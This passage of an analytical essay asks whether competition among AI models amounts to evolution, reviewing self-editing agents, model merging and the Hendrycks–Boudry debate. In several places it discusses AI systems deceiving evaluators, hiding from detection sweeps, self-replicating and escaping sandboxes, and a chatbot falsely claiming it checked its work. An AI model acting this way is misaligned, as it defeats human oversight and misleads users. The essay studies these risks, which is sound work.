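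Their results also come from one model and one kind of task, and they used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds. Other models may respond differently. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which AI agents played a game about giving, and each new generation received advice from the most successful half of the previous one. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. The frozen model therefore seems to affect which new variants appear, even when the selection rules are the same.

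### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent has a prompt and a *scaffold*, the ordinary program that calls the model, shows it files, runs its commands and determines when to stop. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let agents edit their own scaffolds while the models' weights stayed fixed.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Since such proofs are impossible in practice, Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. Their system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and programs it into a copy of its code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores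 lower than its parent.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in Python software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One new feature let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. With another, the agent made several attempts at a task and a model chose the best.

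The evolved scaffold's gains carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

Later agents also built on earlier ones. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a greedy version of the system reached only 39.7 percent on SWE-bench.

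*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a rough counterpart to mating. An agent that has failed a task can read how an agent from another branch of the family handled it, then change its own code in response, without copying the other agent's files. Using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 percent with only 24 rewrites. An earlier method, in which each rewrite drew on a single failure, reached 77.9 percent with the same number of rewrites. Without the comparison between branches, the new system reached 74.6 percent. Liu and colleagues were able to do only a few independent runs, so luck may account for some of these differences.

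Scores from different papers depend on the models and task samples as well as the scaffolds. Liu and colleagues' first agent already solved 68.3 percent of its SWE-bench sample, more than the best agent in the 2025 experiment, mainly because it ran on a newer model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results from several such systems, which also used different models and task samples.

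In the 2025 system, people wrote the procedure for choosing what an agent should improve, and the agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents edit this procedure too. They ran the system five times on two tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. On the first task, median accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent. The first agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. When the researchers kept the original procedure fixed, the median stayed at 0.

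The evolved procedures also produced better agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. This suggests that the source of variation can itself adapt. But the researchers say their results do not establish unbounded improvement, since the models, tasks and scoring rules were all fixed.

### Merged models

*Merging* combines existing weight files into a new one. Suppose two companies each *fine-tune* the same base model, training a copy of it further on their own data. One of the weights is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the first company's version and 0.8 in the second's. An equal merge adds half of each change to the base value, which gives 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this for billions of weights takes far less computation than training a model.

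Because the weights interact, the merged model does not behave like the average of its parents and can surpass both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Takuya Akiba and colleagues combined a Japanese-language model with a mathematics model, using an evolutionary search to choose the proportions. The merged model was good at mathematics in Japanese, an ability that neither parent had.

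Merging becomes cumulative if merged models can be merged again. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, kept an archive of models and repeatedly merged two of them. Each merge picked a random point in the list of weights and mixed the two models' weights in different proportions before and after it. A new model entered the archive if it outperformed the worst one there.

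Abrantes and colleagues first tried this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One parent had learned the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. They left out random mutation because it doesn't work well for large models, so all the variation came from recombining the two parents. The results were worse than in another test that began with random networks and allowed mutation. They attribute the difference to the missing mutation. Merging also makes the models in an archive more alike. To slow this, the method gives a model less credit for solving a problem that many others can solve.

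Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, merged language models and added small random changes to the weights. A separate model kept writing new tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the current population could solve. The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly.

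Groups of eight evolved models had 10.2 percent more coverage on average than a single larger model from the same family. This comparison favours the evolved models because they get eight attempts at each question and the larger model gets only one. Dai and colleagues also asked one of the original small models each question eight times. The evolved groups beat it by only 2.0 percent on average, and in one of the four model families they did slightly worse. So most of the advantage over the larger models probably came from the extra attempts.

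### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning a model leaves the parent file unchanged, and other developers can fine-tune the result again. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the resulting families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 5 were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

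Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data that accompany each model, such as its licence, languages and intended task. Members of the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as we would expect if models inherit these traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which is the reverse of what random mutation would produce.

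To see why, imagine a parent with 100 traits whose children each change 10 of them. If the changes are random, each child differs from the parent in 10 traits and from a sibling in nearly 20. If all the children share eight changes and each makes two more at random, a child still differs from the parent in 10 traits but from a sibling in only about four. Fine-tuned models fit the second pattern because their developers tend to make similar changes.

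The licence differed between parent and child in 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the licences in which 84 percent of the changes went the same way, compared with about half if changes were random. Licences usually changed from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. From parent to child, languages also shifted towards English, and documentation became shorter.

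Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits may explain these trends, but did not test either explanation. Their data describe labels and documents, not behaviour, so they do not show whether fine-tuned chatbots are becoming more flattering or more honest. To study selection, researchers would need to measure how models behave and check whether certain behaviours lead to more use or more descendants.

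### Developers who watch the market

Developers can also respond to market shares when they train their next model. In the invented three-model market, the company behind model A might notice that C is winning and conclude that customers like agreement. It cannot see C's weights, but it can train a new model that agrees with half of all false statements. No mixture of A, B and C could have reached that rate of agreement.

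The company might also be wrong about why C won, which could be, for example, a distribution deal. Even so, if rival developers believe that agreement sells and train for it, agreement will become more common. A shift that did not come from selection among models can therefore influence which new models appear.

OpenAI shaped GPT-5.2 partly in response to GPT-4o's fans, so customers' reactions do reach developers. This case doesn't show how much market share matters compared with research results, costs or safety. Training for popularity can also have side effects. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Batu El and James Zou trained competing agents to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased as well.

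In this process, companies carry over data, methods and ideas from one model to the next, possibly without reusing any weights. Their staff can also foresee some effects of a change. The model that rewrote prompts for Pilgrim and colleagues could not do this, because it had no information about what the market rewarded.

### When AI systems design their descendants

Biologists usually treat mutations as random with respect to what an organism needs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with AI programs that design their own successors. Its model is a version of the replicator-mutator equation with separate generations. A program's fitness is the amount of offspring that each unit of it leaves in the next generation, and humans set this fitness by deciding how much computing power the program's descendants receive. Instead of mutation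 rates, the equation uses the probability that a program will design each of the other possible programs as its successor.

Self-designing programs differ from DNA in the set of possible variants and the paths between them. DNA mutations are usually small and can reverse, so a population under constant conditions tends to settle into a stable mix of types. A self-designing program may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore arranges the programs in an infinite tree, in which each program has one parent and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

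The variation in this model is directed because each program's code determines what kinds of successor it tends to design, but those successors need not be better. If a program with fitness 2 always designs one with fitness 1, which always designs one with fitness 0.5, and so on, average fitness falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because each generation contains only one type.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. If each program starts with one unit, A's line grows to 3 units in the first generation and stays at 3. B's line has 1 unit in the first generation, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, overtaking A's. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its *lineage exponent*, which is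 1 for A and 2 for B.

His main result gives conditions under which fitness does rise. Suppose fitness has an upper limit and at least 5 percent of every program's offspring are "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only exact copies of themselves. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that programs anywhere in the tree can reach. Any other fixed percentage above zero would also work, although a smaller one could slow the process.

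The locked copies preserve each success. Once a very fit program has appeared, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate even if all its other offspring fail, and they eventually outnumber less fit programs. If the only guarantee is that some offspring are at least as fit as their parent, average fitness can keep rising and falling. Exact copying protects improvements that come from another source. The archive in the self-editing agents similarly keeps old versions available after a bad edit.

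Harris also considers evaluators whom an AI system can deceive. He assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception, and that the two are inherited independently. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2, only a program with both at their maximum reaches the maximum fitness of 7. Under the same locking condition, the population approaches this maximum, so deception rises along with capability. This conclusion depends on the two being independent. If deception reduced real capability, the fittest program might have less of either.

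He suggests that replacing human judgment with objective tests could reduce selection for deceiving people, though programs might still find ways to exploit the tests. The token market is a simple example of an objective measure going wrong. Counting tokens involves no human judgment, and no agent needed to deceive anyone, yet the agents' answers became almost useless.

Programs in the model cannot communicate with each other or adjust their designs in response to rivals or people. Each program has only one parent, which rules out merging. The model therefore does not cover Abrantes and colleagues' merged models or a developer who studies the market before training the next model.

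### Finding the unit that varies

To judge whether competition around fixed models can build new traits, first find the unit whose copies differ. Then ask whether later variants build on earlier winners, which is what makes selection cumulative. The answers differ between the cases:

| Case | What passes to the copy or successor | What varies | Who makes the variants | Do later variants build on earlier winners? |
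|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frozen models | The whole weight file | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | A system prompt | Its wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without knowing the market's rules | Yes, but the gain from this is unknown |
| Self-editing agents | Scaffold code | Tools and working methods | The agents, guided by their test records | Yes |
| Merged models | Weights from two parents | How the merge combines them | A search program | Yes, if merged models become parents |
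| Fine-tuned models | Weights from one parent | Weights, licences and languages | Many separate developers | Possible, but Laufer and colleagues did not measure success |
| A company's next model | Data, methods and ideas | Potentially the whole model | The company's staff | Yes, if they build on what succeeded |

Suppose a company writes 50 prompts for one frozen model, tests them for a year and keeps the best. The testing only selects from those 50 and adds no new prompts. If the company instead rewrites the best prompt every month and tests the new versions, the product may end the year with behaviour that none of the first 50 prompts produced. A chart of market shares by model would look the same in both cases if the product sold equally well.

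## The argument from market competition to open-ended adaptation

Several writers argue that competition between AI systems will make them evolve, and that evolution will make them dangerous. Some steps of this argument hold in a market where no model ever changes, and others do not. The full argument has six premises:

1. AI models differ from one another and compete.
2. Differences in their traits cause some models to succeed more than others.
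3. Copies or successors inherit those traits.
4. New heritable variants keep arising.
5. Later variants build on earlier successes, so gains accumulate.
6. The traits that succeed are bad for people.

The first five premises lead to open-ended adaptation, and the sixth makes it a threat. Competition among fixed models satisfies at most the first three. Models A, B and C differ and compete, their traits may explain why C won, and each new copy of C inherits its tendencies. Exact copying satisfies the third premise but rules out the fourth.

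A weaker conclusion requires only the first three premises and the sixth. If an existing model is harmful and its traits attract customers, it may take over the market without anyone changing the model.

### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, arranges the argument differently. He claims that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. In his 2024 lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, he adds that natural selection makes some misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what people want) inevitable. He uses Lewontin's three conditions, which roughly match the first three premises, to show that natural selection applies to AI.

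For the first premise, he expects many AI agents instead of a single dominant one, because different users want different things, groups of varied systems make better decisions, and a varied population is less likely to fail all at once. These are good reasons to expect variety, but they do not show that new variants will keep appearing. He also cites Fisher's theorem to support the claim that more variation means faster adaptation. But in a fixed set of models, selection uses up the variation it depends on.

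For the second premise, he lists traits that could help an AI system spread. It might be useful, or merely appear useful. It might also be hard to switch off, because a company that has built its daily operations around a system will hesitate to remove it. His example from outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer did well partly because Microsoft stopped users from removing it and because some websites required it. Microsoft supplied both advantages. People later abandoned the browser because it was slow and unstable and failed to display many pages properly. The example therefore supports the second premise only for the browser's decline.

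Hendrycks interprets the third premise broadly, requiring only some similarity between one version and the next. A new system can inherit from an old one through copying, modification or imitation, or because developers reuse the same training data. Some similarity is enough for selection to have an effect, but it may not be enough for gains to accumulate. Suppose that each round of selection picks variants one point better than average on some trait, and that their successors keep half of any advantage over the starting level. The average is up by 0.5 points after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never exceeds 1. If successors kept the whole advantage, the average would rise by a point every round as long as better variants kept appearing.

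The fourth and fifth premises appear mainly in a story he calls speculative. In it, companies give their AI agents different goals and constraints, and a less responsible company replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Later, AI systems develop their own successors and edit their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that many small, fast changes add up to large ones. This argument is plausible only if each generation can differ from the last.

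His historical evidence for the sixth premise also depends on new systems. He describes how AI became harder to inspect and control as it moved from IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules, to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, and then to large language models. Competition may have led companies to adopt these systems, but researchers had to invent them. Customers could not have produced a language model by choosing among chess computers.

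Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" in two senses. In the 2023 paper, it describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others and with or without intention. An honest, accurate model that takes customers from worse ones fits that description fairly well, yet it harms only its rivals' owners. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside describe selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Successful traits are almost certain to be selfish in the first sense, but whether they are selfish in the second has to be shown case by case.

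### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that pays more attention to where new variants come from. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, names several trends that push AI in this direction:

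- evolutionary search for better prompts and models
- learning rules that improve themselves
- agents that reward and deploy themselves
- AI programs that write code for robots and other software.

All of these change a prompt, a set of weights or a program, and they do not include customers switching between finished models.

The three researchers distinguish two settings in which such systems could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it. An example they give of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Copying errors supply new variants. Parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved there, although none of these programs was intelligent.

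*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, doubts that breeding AI will stay safe. Farmers bred cattle and maize for traits that had little to do with people's ability to control their reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape control. Manipulation doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any. The article also warns that attempts to control reproduction select for the ability to escape control, unless the control is perfect.

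That warning is partly true even of programs that never change. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an easily detected rogue program and 10 copies of a well-hidden one are running on the internet. Each weekly sweep removes 99 percent of the easily detected copies and half of the hidden ones. After one sweep, about 10 easily detected copies and 5 hidden ones remain, and after two, nearly all the survivors are hidden ones. The sweeps have selected for hiding, but the survivors hide no better than before, and a few more sweeps will probably remove them all. If the programs can vary as they copy themselves, they might eventually produce a version that the sweeps almost never catch.

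### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that these conditions are minimal and that populations can be more or less Darwinian in several ways. The clearest cases have plenty of new variation, accurate but imperfect inheritance, and small changes that tend to have small effects. Their marginal cases include things that reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation, such as most computer viruses. Frozen AI models belong in the same category.

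They also point out that Hendrycks does not say whether AI's mutations would be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one copying error per ten billion DNA letters. At that rate, copying a genome of three billion letters would introduce a mutation about one time in three. But a company can check each copy of a weight file against the original and discard any that differ, so almost all new variation in AI has to come from deliberate changes.

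Boudry and Friederich argue that deliberate change makes AI less like a wild species. Engineers can foresee some effects of what they do, make large leaps and borrow from unrelated systems. So much borrowing tangles the lines of descent, and natural selection "loses traction". This is a reasonable point about how well Darwin's theory describes AI, but it doesn't show that adaptation will be slow. Borrowing can combine two good ideas that would otherwise have to arise in the same line, much as mating combined useful gene variants in the Illinois maize.

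They therefore compare AI to domestic animals. Boudry wrote for Human Progress that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Dog breeders select strongly against attacks on people, so most dogs are safe to live with. Pit bulls show that the result depends on what the breeder wants. Similarly, AI companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so competition to satisfy them need not favour selfish ones.

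The comparison is less reassuring about traits that breeders do not select for. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A buyer who wants a cheap chatbot may likewise get one that guesses a lot. Domestication gives people control over which systems spread, but they still have to notice which other traits spread with those systems.

A breeder's test can also miss some of what it is meant to detect. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of them deceptive, and a safety test that detects 15 of the 20. Discarding those 15 lowers the share of deceptive models from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But the test cannot detect the five that remain, so running it again will not help.

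### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered the April paper in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a PNAS commentary that July. Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a longer version of the reply and responds to three objections that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had raised against the comparison with domestication.

They had objected that nobody controls AI centrally. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry replies that domestication was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops, often without a plan. Because they wanted different things, they produced many breeds instead of one dominant type.

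The second objection was that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry agrees that this can do harm, but he compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from people's intentions and not from blind evolution. This fairly answers the claim that the model is pursuing its own interests, but users are equally badly off whether a profit motive or blind selection made the model addictive.

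The third concerned deception, which they said current models already show. Boudry thinks this is mostly imitation, because a language model continues whatever story it is given, and its training text is full of people who deceive. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception seems to lower a model's fitness. Retraining can have this effect only on deception that the developers detect.

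In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits the chance of finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry later answered in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked without understanding genes or embryos. But dog breeders did not have to worry about one bad puppy among a million otherwise identical ones. A model that fails catastrophically once in a million requests has about a 1 percent chance of failing during a test of 10,000 requests. Over a billion requests, it will fail about a thousand times.

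The reply also cites studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues say this copying did not result from evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Whether it would begin depends on the fourth premise. A frozen agent that spreads exact copies of itself across the internet has escaped human control of its reproduction and could do a great deal of damage, but its copies would not adapt. They could start to adapt if each copy rewrote its own instructions or tools and passed on the changes.

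The argument about breeders and ecosystems is therefore separate from the argument about fixed sets. One is about who decides what spreads and the other is about whether anything new arises, and all four combinations are possible:

| | No new variants | New variants that build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide what spreads** | Customers choosing among frozen models | Illinois maize, self-editing coding agents that researchers score |
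| **Nobody decides what spreads** | A frozen agent that copies itself exactly | Tierra, bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics |

Boudry correctly classes the self-editing Darwin Gödel Machine as a case of selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determined which agents had offspring. But the agents still built on each other's improvements, and the Illinois maize kept gaining protein for decades although breeders controlled every mating. Human control can influence the direction of adaptation without stopping it, so domestication is an objection to the sixth premise, not to the fourth or fifth.

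Both sides want to prevent AI agents from replicating in the wild, but they disagree about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds that this principle tends to leave out what is lost by giving up a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He also expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Some readers of his essay were unconvinced. One said that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. If that is true, the incident shows that agents can escape and do harm, but it doesn't show that they evolve.

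### Selfishness, survival and the call for a model

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute a different part of the argument in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among the writers who have warned that AI may evolve out of control, so Ramsey and Tao reject one explanation of the danger without denying that the danger exists. In the token market of Pilgrim's experiment, harm arose without selfish aims, because the agents came to give useless answers without knowing about the market or trying to survive in it. Hendrycks could still call this outcome selfish, since his definition does not require intent. The sixth premise is easier to defend if it refers to harmful traits in general, because a trait can spread and hurt people whether or not it serves the AI system in any meaningful sense.

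The technology researcher Eric Drexler, quoted by Boudry, argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler also notes that many AI products combine dozens of models, which software starts for a brief task and then shuts down, so there may be no lasting individual whose survival is at stake.

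Boudry is right about training, which is where models acquire most of their abilities. But after release, customers and companies choose among whole models, and some disappear. He goes too far when he writes that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. If customers prefer a chatbot that falsely assures them it has checked its work, its owner will run more copies of it. This can happen without the chatbot wanting it or its weights changing. Selection therefore acts on whole models, but in a market where no new variants appear, it only affects how common each model is.

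In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model of how AI would lead to human extinction, comparable to the models used for epidemics and climate change. He was criticising arguments about AI catastrophe in general, but his request suits the evolutionary version well. The replicator equation models the first three premises. Harris's 2026 theory of self-designing programs adds the fourth and fifth, and gives conditions under which deception increases. No one has fitted either model to a real AI market. Researchers would need to measure how much a harmful trait increases an AI model's use, how much of the trait passes to the next model, and how often new models have more of it than the worst existing model.

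Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a similar demand of the PNAS paper. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model's abilities and the whole system around it. Such an assessment could distinguish a chatbot with fixed instructions from an agent that runs on the same weights but rewrites its instructions every night.

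### Developers never stop releasing models

One objection to reasoning about a fixed set of models is that real sets never stay fixed for long. The biologist Rob Brooks observes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new AI model adds to the variation on which natural selection acts. A market of frozen models would then be only a snapshot of a process that includes new variation.

How much a snapshot can tell us depends on how far shares move before the next release. Suppose a model starts with 10 percent of the market, and compare its use with the combined use of its rivals. If that ratio keeps doubling at a steady pace, the replicator equation gives these shares:

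| The ratio doubles every | After 1 week | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.1% | 11.7% | 18% |
| 3 months | 10.5% | 18% | 64% |
| Month | 11.5% | 47% | 99.8% |
| Week | 18% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Three months is a realistic gap between one developer's releases. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 4 Sonnet three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the ratio of a model's market share to the rest of the market's doubles every month, the model can go from a tenth of the market to nearly half in that time. Across the whole industry, releases come almost every week, and in its first week the same model gains only 1.5 percentage points. Some real shifts are faster. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, gained a very large share in the first week after its release.

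Grok was itself a new release, as were most of the models that have gained share quickly. Filtering is still relevant because, once Grok was released, the customers who moved to it were choosing among models that already existed. The market alternates between adding new variants and filtering existing ones, sometimes within days, and the rules for a fixed set describe the filtering.

Most releases also do not change the limits for a particular trait. In the invented market, a fourth chatbot that agrees with 25 percent of false statements would leave the ceiling at model C's 40 percent until somebody releases a model that agrees more often than C. For a trait that developers test for and try to avoid, the set could stay fixed in this sense through dozens of releases.

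A steady supply of new models does not guarantee accumulation either. Suppose developers release one new chatbot every quarter and set its rate of agreement anywhere between 10 and 40 percent, without considering which earlier models sold well. After a hundred releases, no model's rate exceeds 40 percent. Now suppose each developer instead copies the market leader and adds five percentage points to its rate of agreement. If the newest model always becomes the leader before the next one arrives, the rate rises from 40 to 60 percent in a year.

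That trend depends on customers switching quickly. If no new chatbot overtakes C within a quarter, every developer will keep copying C, and every new chatbot will agree with 45 percent of false statements. Rapid releases can therefore make it harder for gains to accumulate through market share, because market shares have less time to change before developers choose which model to copy. Developers can avoid this delay by copying whichever model scores best on a test, but then they are selecting by test score instead of market share.

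The objection is right about long periods, because nobody could forecast from today's list of models what new ones will do several years from now. It is also right if developers or agents modify systems continuously, as when an agent edits its own code every hour. The set of systems then doesn't stay fixed long enough for the fixed-set rules to be much use.

### Two forecasts

The warnings about AI evolution contain two forecasts that require different evidence. One is that an existing harmful model will become dominant. The other is that competition will produce a harmful trait that no model has yet.

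Filtering alone can quickly make the first come true. A model that begins with 1 percent of the market and doubles its use relative to its rivals every month will have half the market in less than seven months. Filtering is therefore enough to support one of Hendrycks's most worrying claims, that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. It takes only one careless developer to write "don't get caught breaking the law" into an agent's instructions. If customers then prefer that agent because it gets more done, it can spread without further changes, so the claim doesn't depend on AI continuing to evolve.

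Who holds the weights partly determines whether anyone can reverse the spread. The owner of a closed model can withdraw it from every customer at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, though those people may stop using it.

The second forecast requires the fourth premise. Customers who choose among three honest models will not end up with a deceptive one, however fierce the competition, unless somebody changes a model, its instructions or its tools, or releases another model. A single change could introduce one harmful trait, but a long series of increasingly harmful traits would also require the fifth premise, with each new version building on what succeeded before.

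A model can have a trait that nobody has seen yet. If it fails once in a million requests, it had that tendency on the day of its release. As its share grows, it handles more requests and produces more failures, so the danger may seem to have evolved when only the number of requests has changed. To check, investigators could run the original weights and instructions on the requests that caused the failures. If the model fails at the same rate as before, filtering and growth are enough to explain the increase.

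A larger population makes a rare mutation more likely only if its members can change. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that a mutation with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring has to escape only once, and that the population of AIs is already huge. If a million agents each made an independent change to their own code, the chance that at least one would produce such a mutation would be about 63 percent, whereas a million exact copies of a frozen model would have no chance of producing it.
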